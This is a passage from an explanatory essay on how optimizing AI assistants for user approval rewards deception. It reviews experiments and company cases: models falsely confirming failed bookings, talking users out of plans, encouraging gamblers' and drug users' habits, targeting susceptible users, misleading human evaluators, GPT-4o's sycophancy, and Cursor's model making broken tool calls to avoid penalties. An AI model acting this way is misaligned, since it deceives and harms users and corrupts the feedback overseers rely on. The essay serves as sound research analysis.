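If discovered deception is penalized no more than an honest failure (*L* = 1), hiding a failure earns more reward on average than admitting it, unless discovery is certain. If the penalty is four times as large, hiding still earns more as long as the company learns of fewer than 40% of cases. Suppose 60% of customers notice a missing refund, a third of those report it, and the company links half of the reports to the original chat. The chance of discovery, *d*, is then only 10%, and *L* would have to exceed 19 to make hiding worse than admitting the failure. The objection is strong for a missing refund, which the company can look up, but weak for bad advice that the user never connects with the outcome.

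A company could avoid the delay by using simulated outcomes like those of Liang and colleagues. They suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulating model's prompt so that the assistant's claims can't influence the result.

Users might also learn what the assistant is like and stop believing its promises, which in theory could solve the whole problem. Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knows the agent's policy and how the task works, and reasons perfectly, then observed and true returns are equal on average. Such an evaluator could give correct feedback without watching. Emmons and colleagues show that people who know an assistant's policy can form accurate probabilities even when it withholds information, though they remain less certain. If the policy keeps changing, they also need to know how it changes, and users can hardly know that when a model is updated every few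 hours or weeks. They can distrust the assistant in general, but then they will also mark down honest promises of a refund.

### If repair is easier than concealment

The fourth premise is the easiest to reject in particular cases. An assistant that can issue a refund with one command has little reason to falsely claim that it issued one, and a coding model can often fix a simple bug as easily as hide it.

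In the parcel example, refunds score slightly higher than false promises, so strong training eventually makes refunds the most common reply. This happens only if the model already produces the repair sometimes and users prefer it to the concealed fault. If the shop hasn't given its assistant a way to issue refunds, only the admission and the false promise remain, and strong training leads to false promises almost every time. The result is the same if users can't tell the repair from the concealed fault and the repair has a drawback they do notice, such as a longer wait.

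Training is therefore most likely to reward hiding faults on tasks that are too hard for the model. Users are often least able to check the results of these tasks. As a model becomes more capable, it may start to fix faults it used to hide, but only if fixing them still earns a higher reward than hiding them.

### If other signals or limits keep it in check

Few developers train on user feedback alone. Meta, for example, combined users' heart reactions with rewards for helpfulness and safety. Other rewards can outweigh the gain from hiding faults. According to Li and colleagues, it is sufficient that, for every deceptive policy, the expected penalty is larger than the extra benefit the policy gets from evaluation errors.

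In the CUDA example with 50% suspicion, hiding errors makes a policy look 1.5 better than it is, but also reduces its true return by 0.5. The open policy looks exactly as good as it is, so the hiding policy appears better by 1.0. An expected penalty above 1.0 is therefore enough to make the open policy score higher. Since half of the installations fail, the penalty for each hidden failure found must be more than 2 if a check finds them all, and more than 8 if it finds one in four.

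The check has to use information that users lack. Annotators who judge helpfulness from the same reply the customer saw will reward the false refund promise too. *Reward hacking* means exploiting a measure at the expense of the goal behind it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) traces one form of it to an objective that rewards changing people's beliefs without specifying how. Rewarding customer satisfaction has the same problem unless another signal covers how the assistant achieves it.

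Developers also commonly limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. In the formula of Shapira and colleagues, a tighter limit means a smaller *β*. This limit works well against behavior that is rare to begin with. Suppose an assistant makes a false promise in one reply out of 1,000, and the promise scores 1 point more than the alternative. With *β* = 2, training raises the share of replies with the false promise to only 0.7%. But if the company repeats the training, starting each round from the latest model, the share reaches 5% after the second round and 29% after the third, because the limit only slows the increase.

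Shapira and colleagues propose stopping the increase altogether by subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a user's mistake. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement at its original level. In the simple case where every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correcting one, that penalty is 1 point. They have not tested this version in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

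Such a penalty requires a reliable way to detect the behavior, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training can also exploit a detector's mistakes.

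## Experiments that trained models to win approval

The formal argument shows that training on feedback can reward hiding faults, but not how readily a language model learns to do it. Two teams tested this in 2024. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on approximations of human judgment and then had people check the answers (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). The models in both studies are now very old, and a later critique disputes part of the evidence.

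### Four settings with simulated users

Williams and colleagues study *feedback gaming*, their term for raising ratings in ways other than behaving better. They built four settings in which bad behavior could earn good ratings.

| Setting | What the user brings | What earns a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Support for the habit | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
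| Booking assistance | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | No mention that the booking failed | To hide the failure |
| Action advice | Doubts about trying something risky for the first time | The user does it and enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

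The small model being trained, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, never saw the same opening situation twice, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 of them. In most settings, a second copy of Llama played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, because the simulated users were bad at giving an occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down directly. So 12.5% of all conversations had feedback, compared with about 2% or less for the AI assistants at Google and Ai2.

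The researchers then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies like the good examples more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. Unlike many training methods, KTO doesn't need two answers to the same message, so it suits thumbs ratings. The updated model held new conversations, which the simulated users rated, and the cycle continued until ratings stopped rising. For testing, they chose the version with the highest ratings, as a company probably would.

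The original model had been through safety training and rarely gave harmful replies, except in some action-advice cases. But harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Nobody had shown the model examples of manipulation. Its replies varied slightly by chance, and training reinforced those that users liked.

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was considering stealing medication from her pharmacy and selling it to buy tickets. The trained model called the plan clever, described the theft as borrowing, and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

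### The booking assistant

In a typical booking conversation, a user asked for three tickets to a Broadway show and gave the date and theater. The assistant called a booking tool, which returned an error. The user could see the chat but not the tool, so they would learn of the error only if the assistant told them.

Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Over the course of training, it stopped doing so and learned three other responses:

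- It falsely said that the booking had succeeded.
- It raised doubts about the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.
- It carried on as if nothing had happened, for instance by asking for more details.

All three are forms of complaint suppression, since the booking has still failed but the user has less reason to object. The setting made this outcome likely because the tool always failed, so the assistant could never earn a high rating by making the booking. Conversations also ended after at most two assistant replies, so no user could leave a bad rating after arriving at the theater without a ticket.

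The habit could also spread between tasks. A model trained only on action advice consistently lied about bookings too.

### Singling out susceptible users

Although anyone can fall for a false booking confirmation, not everyone wants a therapist to encourage their drinking, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of users. Susceptible users rewarded such encouragement, while the others rewarded appropriate advice. The assistant received notes that hinted at each user's type, describing susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

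Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating the other 98% properly. Susceptible users fared about as badly as when they made up a larger share of users.

To see why training favors this behavior, suppose 200 of 10,000 users are susceptible. They rate sound advice 3 out of 10 and encouragement 9, while the others rate sound advice 8 and encouragement 2.

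| What the assistant does | Average rating | Users given harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 7.90 | 0 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 | 10,000 |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | **8.02** | 200 |

Targeting gives the highest average rating. A company would see its ratings improve slightly, and 200 of its least satisfied users would now appear in the statistics among its most satisfied.

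To target users, the model needs some way of telling them apart. Let *p* be the probability that a user is susceptible, given everything the model can see. If encouragement gains *g* rating points with a susceptible user and loses *l* points with anyone else, it raises the expected rating when

*p* · *g* > (1 − *p*) · *l*.

With no clue, *p* is 0.02, so encouragement has a positive expected value only if the gain is more than 49 times the loss. In the example, the gain and loss are both 6 points, so *p* must exceed 0.5, which it does if a sentence in the notes raises it to 0.9.

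The clue can be unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of both kinds of users, the researchers replaced the description of character with a favorite color, red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The model learned the harmful behavior faster than before, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more cautious. When both groups' opening messages came from the same pool and only the users' later reactions distinguished them, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. It had learned to probe users but often misjudged them.

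One weakness is that the researchers measured harm with GPT-4o-mini, which labeled encouragement of milder habits such as overeating as harmful only if it also had information that the user was gullible. This would exaggerate the contrast between the two groups in mild cases. It matters less for drug use or violence, where the grader labeled encouragement as harmful without that information.

The blog post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* suggests that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share. A model might learn to manipulate a small fraction of users, just as it can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up a tiny part of its training data. If this is right, a large company is more exposed than a small one, since 2% of a million users is 20,000 people.

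Random audits would probably miss this behavior because it is rare. If 2% of therapy conversations are harmful and therapy makes up 1% of a chatbot's traffic, only one conversation in 5,000 is affected. An auditor who suspected the pattern could look specifically at vulnerable users, but would first have to know what distinguishes them.

### Two attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first tried adding safety data, which consists of answers that people have compared for harmlessness, to the training. The data came from two public collections, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. Harmful behavior fell only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) returned to the therapy setting and found that safety training can either increase or reduce the harm caused by training for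 approval, depending on how the setting is designed. Developers therefore can't assume that a result from one product will hold in another.

The researchers also tried using GPT-4o-mini to filter the conversations selected for training, removing those it classified as harmful, whatever the user's rating. They tested several versions, including one with a list of written principles, one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2, and one that used rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version reliably prevented it.

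Filtering with the judge failed for different reasons in different settings. For therapy and politics, the judge recognized most of the harmful conversations. By the end of training, it was removing nearly all therapy conversations, yet the model continued to produce harmful ones. The blog post's explanation is that ratings in the remaining examples still favored more harmful replies. For example, the judge might accept three replies with harm scores of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9, which users rate 5, 6 and 7. None is bad enough to remove, but together they teach the model that more encouragement earns a higher rating, and it goes on to give replies with a harm score of 4. To prevent this, a company would have to remove unacceptable answers and also check whether users give higher ratings to the more harmful of the acceptable ones.

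For bookings and action advice, the judge often failed to detect the harm. In the booking setting, it did so even though it was shown the failed tool call and told that the user could not see it and that hiding an error was deception. With the filter in place, the assistant stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead talked users out of booking. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll gives the example of a user who wanted tickets for an international film festival. The assistant replied that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

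For anyone who relies on complaints, this fault is worse than the lie because it will probably never produce any. A customer with a false confirmation will find out at the cinema and may complain, but a customer who has decided not to go has nothing to discover. The filter removed only the version of the fault that would eventually have led to complaints.

The error message in the booking conversations may have contributed to this result. It included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error. This was presumably meant to stop the assistant from offering another purchase, but it may also have made the model more likely to discourage the user.

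Carroll compares such fixes to whack-a-mole, because the ratings still reward manipulation after a developer has removed one form of it. An audience member asked whether a company could find susceptible users and exclude their ratings from training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, since the trained model could sometimes identify the trait that made a user susceptible, but he had not worked it out. Excluding these ratings would also leave the model with less feedback on how to help the people who most need protection.

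### What standard tests detected

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models with general safety tests, which a company might hope would catch the problem before release. Two tests measured sycophancy and one measured toxic language. The first sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer, and the second checks whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user claims to like it. The toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences.

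Scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed after training. Both rose a little when models were trained on therapy or politics with only susceptible users. When 2% of therapy users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training. Sycophancy fell for the model trained on action advice. Adding safety data to the therapy training improved the scores but left the harmful behavior largely in place, so a company that relied on these tests would have thought the problem was solved.

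The tests contain no gullible patient asking for permission to gamble, so they don't trigger the behavior. In a reply to a comment on the blog post, the researchers guessed that adding a description of a susceptible user to each test question would produce much worse scores. This seems likely, but adding a description helps only if the tester knows which one to add. A judge model can find overt cases by reading the kinds of conversations the model was trained on, though outsiders usually can't get such conversations.

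When the researchers had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it wrote that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine, but that the doctors were wrong. Occasionally it wrote openly about exploiting a user's weakness. These passages are weak evidence of intent, because the instructions pushed the model hard to explain its motives and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer. They do suggest that a monitor looking for stated bad intentions would miss many cases.

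### People who had to judge the answers

Wen and colleagues used people instead of a simulated user at the final stage. They used two tasks with known correct answers to test whether training makes a model more correct or only more convincing.

In the reading task, the model received a question about a long text, usually around 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), and two possible answers. It had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to write a Python program that passed a set of tests, 34 on average. The experiments used two small models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming.

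The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgments of arguments about such texts. The other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers first watched how people check code. These people wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers based the reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. The correlation between this reward and human judgments was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different people's judgments and 0.49 between actual correctness and human judgments.

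After the model was trained, 35 experienced readers and ten students with Python experience evaluated answers to 250 questions per task. They did not know whether each answer came from the original or the trained model. The readers had three minutes and could consult the text, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
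|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong judgments, before → after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted as right, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so the gain in approval was mostly undeserved. With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The last row compares only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't distorted by one model attempting easier questions. If a wrong answer that a reader rejects counts as a noticed failure, *n* in the complaint formula fell from 59% to 35% for reading with the task-specific reward.

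Programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators hadn't become careless. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, which is too many for the result to come from a few gullible people.

The evaluators' comments help explain how the answers misled them. On the reading task, the original model often argued for one answer and then drifted to the other, which alerted evaluators to the error. The trained model stuck to its choice and supported it with invented statistics or selectively chosen quotations. On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and had fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, while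 the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

### A control trained on the truth

Wen and colleagues trained further models on true correctness to test whether any training makes a model more convincing, whatever it rewards. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing all the tests. People then evaluated the results on 160 of the original 250 questions.

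Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators accepted wrong answers much less often than when models were trained on the flawed rewards. This is good evidence that the flawed rewards, rather than training in general, were the main reason the models misled evaluators.

The control also shows a drawback of rewarding only the final answer. Training did not reward the reading model for good explanations, and evaluators often found its arguments unconvincing and marked themselves as unsure. A company comparing the two models by user approval might have rejected the more accurate one. In programming, by contrast, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better.

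### Was the training set up properly?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, is the most detailed criticism. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment they criticize shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training. Carroll also co-led the study with simulated users.

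The critics found that the code for the reading task cut the texts to around 480 tokens during training. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened texts, it judged that 86% to 89% lacked enough information to answer the questions. A model that answered all the answerable questions correctly and guessed the rest would get only about 56% right. The reward models weren't given the text, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded good. When the critics reran the original training with the general reward, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

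Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the reward model the full text. They also switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to 50% in the original experiment.

To test whether the missing text explained the difference, the critics removed it again and kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the result didn't meet their definition of reward hacking. This comparison doesn't support the critique's summary, which blames the problem entirely on the missing text, because the problem disappeared while the text was still missing. The newer model or the new instructions must have played a part, but the critics didn't have the computing time to find out which.

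Wen and colleagues defend their design in a longer version of the critique. They say they made the reward models flawed on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long article either. They neither told the model to deceive nor rewarded deception directly. They add that popular training software often shortens texts, and that companies with fewer resources than a leading lab may do the same.

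Their reply is convincing about the reward model but less so about the model being trained. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarize a contract often hasn't read it, so their rating depends on how the summary sounds. But the chatbot normally has the whole contract and can use it instead of bluffing. The critics' runs don't cover this case, where the model has the text and the judge doesn't. Both had the text in one run, and neither had it in the other.

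The critics also didn't repeat the human evaluation, and a model that is right 72% of the time may still have become better at defending its wrong answers. They reran only one of the three setups. For programming, they found that the study's code truncated about a third of the task descriptions and limited the length of programs, which might encourage dense code that is hard to check. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The critique therefore does the least to weaken the programming result, an 18-point rise in accepted errors.

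*Machine Bullshit* (2025) used RLHF to raise the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On Marketplace, one of its benchmarks, four kinds of misleading language became more common: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true.

### Simulated users, small models and rigged settings

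A language model playing a drug user may give different ratings than real drug users would. Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of real users respond as the simulated ones did, because the trained model found and targeted a minority of 2%. This reply is strong for sycophantic therapy, since Cheng and colleagues later found that real people rate flattering advice more highly. It is weaker for action advice, where the simulation made harmful choices turn out pleasantly.

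Both studies used small models. Williams and colleagues repeated their experiment with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behavior rose significantly in each. This rules out a quirk of one model, but even the largest is far weaker than current products. A stronger model could recognize susceptible users from subtler clues, but it could also complete more tasks honestly, as the newer model in the critique of the reading experiment may have done.

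Critics could also object that the researchers built their settings to be exploited, since real booking tools usually work. Williams and colleagues answer that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does. Rare booking failures might still teach a model to lie if a large service has enough of them, just as a small share of susceptible users was enough in the therapy setting. But a real assistant could also learn to try again or suggest another website, and neither could succeed in the experiment. The results therefore show that training for approval can produce manipulation and that the manipulation can survive common safeguards, but they provide no failure rate that a company could apply to its own product.

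The particular training method probably didn't cause the manipulation, since an alternative that imitates only the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. Training over longer conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm. Williams and colleagues expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, which is plausible, but their study didn't test this.

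The researchers also expect user feedback to be easier to game than annotators' judgments. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share. It may have a lot of information about a user, particularly if the product stores memories of earlier conversations. Testing this on real people would mean repeatedly releasing a model that might encourage their addictions, which the researchers considered too costly and possibly unethical. Evidence about real users therefore has to come mainly from products that companies have already trained on feedback.

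## What happened when companies optimized products on user feedback

Experiments with simulated users can show that a model learns to hide a failed booking, but they can't show what happens when millions of real customers supply the feedback. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have each described a model that learned unwanted behavior when they trained it on real users' reactions. The complaint formula helps to compare the three cases by what may have changed: the failure rate *f*, the share of failures that users notice (*n*) or report (*r*), or none of these.

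### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in the weight given to the predicted chance of a heart. That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while the weights for helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. They then randomly assigned users to one of the versions and collected at least a million messages for each.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
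|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is far too large to be luck. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million messages. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, but one user can leave many hearts.

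Helpfulness, Meta's measure of answer quality, fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the score comes from a reward model and has no natural zero. In reward models of this type, the gap between two scores predicts how often annotators would prefer one answer to the other. The gap of 0.25 between the original chatbot and the one trained most heavily on hearts corresponds to 1 / (1 + *e*^(−0.25)), so annotators would prefer the original's answer about 56% of the time. This is a modest loss, since 50% would mean no difference.

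The most visible change was in tone, as the heart-trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their replies were about as long as before. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for improving tone and style.

### Why a goodbye earned hearts

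People often put a heart on the last message of a chat that went well. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The users were presumably satisfied before the chatbot said goodbye. A reward model that learns only which messages have hearts can't distinguish messages that satisfy users from messages that appear when users are already satisfied, an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law.

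The chatbot began saying goodbye at the wrong times. In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version that weighted hearts most heavily said goodbye after every message. Both heart-trained versions also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question. Unlike a question, which invites the user to type an answer, a farewell leaves little to do except react.

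The word "bye" accounts for little of the 28% gain. The share of messages containing it rose by about two percentage points, and such messages receive twice the average number of hearts, so they would add about 2% to the total even if a needless goodbye received as many hearts as a natural one. Most of the gain must come from the warmer tone and other ways of closing a chat.

A chatbot can also raise the rate by ending chats early, because Meta counted hearts per message. If a user leaves one heart in a chat with ten replies, the rate is 10%. If the chatbot ends the chat after eight replies and the user still leaves one heart, the rate is 12.5%.

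Hearts could have increased without a change in any quantity in the complaint formula, if satisfied users became more likely to say so. Judging by the helpfulness and safety scores, the failure rate may have risen slightly. The goodbyes could also have lowered *r*, since a user who spots a mistake after the chatbot has said goodbye has to reopen the conversation to object. The test didn't measure this, because it counted hearts rather than complaints.

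Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because they correlate with loyalty. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. That correlation comes from users who left hearts of their own accord, so it doesn't show that a chatbot trained to collect more hearts will keep more people.

Meta addressed this by limiting the weight given to predicted hearts. At a weight of 0.1, the researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes, although the word still became almost three times as common. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting.

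### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI acknowledges that it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. As a joke, one user proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and the chatbot answered that the plan had potential. OpenAI changed the model's general instructions late on April 27 and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

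OpenAI only partly blames the new reward based on thumbs ratings. It had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Its early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), explains the problem more simply, saying that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI had used thumbs ratings before. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, describes them as a normal part of shaping a model's behavior and says that this update focused too much on short-term feedback.

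A small example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering reply 0.3 points lower than a frank one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.6 points higher. If the main reward has weight *w* and the thumbs reward has weight 1 − *w*, flattery earns more when

0.6(1 − *w*) > 0.3*w*, or *w* < 2/3.

With *w* = 0.8, the frank reply is ahead by 0.12 points. One change lowers *w* to 0.7 and cuts that lead to 0.03. A second change of the same size lowers *w* to 0.6 and puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.06. A team that tested each change separately would see the frank reply stay ahead both times.

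OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch. The new version did well in automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec discourages it. In the A/B test, users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Some of the experts who test each model by hand thought it felt slightly off.

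Accounts differ on how specific that warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. In both accounts, the company launched the update because users in the test had liked it, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

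### Why users liked it in the test and complained after launch

In the formula, *f* rose, because flattery was a failure by OpenAI's own written standard. Users in the A/B test either did not notice the flattery or did not mind it. That is plausible if each person judged one answer at a time, since a compliment can seem sincere until the user learns that everyone gets the same one. After launch, people could compare conversations in public and test the model with deliberately bad ideas, so *n* probably rose within days.

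The size of the audience also mattered. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, while OpenAI describes the test group only as a small number of users. Suppose one user in 100,000 recognizes the flattery and complains about it publicly. A test with 50,000 users would probably produce no such complaint, but the full launch would produce about 5,000. The company would learn much more from the launch, even if the average rating were the same as in the test.

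User feedback helped expose the problem as well as cause it. OpenAI lists feedback among the signals it monitored over the weekend before deciding that the model fell short. It doesn't specify which kind, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT's most vocal users complained right away. A rating of a single answer is very different evidence from a public complaint about a pattern of answers, even if the same person provides both.

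Users were much less effective at getting a milder form of the same fault fixed. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at math, science and coding than older ones. Some of the earliest warnings about ChatGPT's behavior that spring had also looked like praise, so a search for complaints would have missed them. In March, Altman and other executives received emails from people who said that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had.

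### What OpenAI has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and offer an early trial to users who want to give direct feedback. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead of short-term reactions.

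In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said the company had "changed how we use feedback", but did not explain how. It also said the company was improving its measures of long-term usefulness and tracking whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return rates are a doubtful safeguard, since the withdrawn update had done well on daily return rates.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less in replies to paying users.

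The A/B figures come from a random sample of replies, so they don't depend on who chose to leave a rating. But training on a sycophancy score may also teach a model to flatter in ways the score misses, and a test that uses a similar score would miss them too. This makes outside studies valuable. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* mentions two. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit lab Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

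OpenAI also trained GPT-5 not to hide failures. It gave the model impossible tasks, for example ones where a tool returned errors, and rewarded it for reporting that it could not complete them. The table compares the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3, the reasoning model it replaced.

| Situation | Deceptive replies, o3 | Deceptive replies, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Web search with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
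| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The simulated booking assistant was not rewarded for honest answers that a user might dislike. In OpenAI's tasks, the developers can reward such answers because they know that success is impossible.

After OpenAI reduced flattery in GPT-5, some users found the model cold and felt that they had lost a friend. If the new answers were better by OpenAI's standard, these complaints count toward *a*, the share of good answers that users complain about. OpenAI soon made the model warmer, and its announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, says that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. The company was still under commercial pressure. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included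 increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Newer tests rely less on ratings. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Automated graders then look for undesirable behavior. Across several releases, the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst were off by a factor of about ten. The method avoids the selection bias in ratings because users don't have to submit any. However, it can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and because it replaces only one reply at a time, it can't show how a new model draws a user deeper into a false belief over several replies.

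OpenAI still uses complaints, but more suitably, as a source of hard test cases. According to its August 2026 system card, *GPT-5.6*, the company collected conversations in which users had reported factual errors and tested new models on them. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower than its predecessor's, both on these conversations and on two other sets of difficult questions. OpenAI states that the reported conversations are not representative of normal use. That would matter if it were using them to estimate how often ChatGPT is wrong, but it doesn't matter for finding hard cases. The card also covers emotional reliance, but it has no separate section on sycophancy.

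### Broken tool calls at Cursor

Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August 2026, is now part of Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor's coding model, Composer, learns mainly from simulated programming tasks, but Jackson and colleagues describe an additional stage that uses real customers' sessions. In each cycle of about five hours, Cursor turns billions of tokens from these sessions into rewards and uses them to adjust the model.

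Cursor keeps each cycle short so that the feedback comes from the same version of the model it is about to adjust, or nearly the same. With older feedback, training is more likely to push a behavior past the point where it still helps.

Composer has to call tools to work on a program, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the tool call was invalid, presumably because it looked like useless data. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, since those calls never led to a negative reward.

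Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. If the chance of success is *p*, an honest attempt scores 2*p* − 1 on average. A broken call gets the example discarded, so it has no effect on training, which is like a score of 0. That is better than an honest attempt whenever *p* is below one half. Now suppose users bring 700 easy tasks, of which Composer can solve 90%, and 300 hard ones, of which it can solve 20%.

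| | Tries every task | Makes broken calls on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that Cursor records | 1,000 | 700 |
| Recorded successes | 690 | 630 |
| Recorded success rate | 69% | 90% |
| Tasks actually solved | 69% | 63% |

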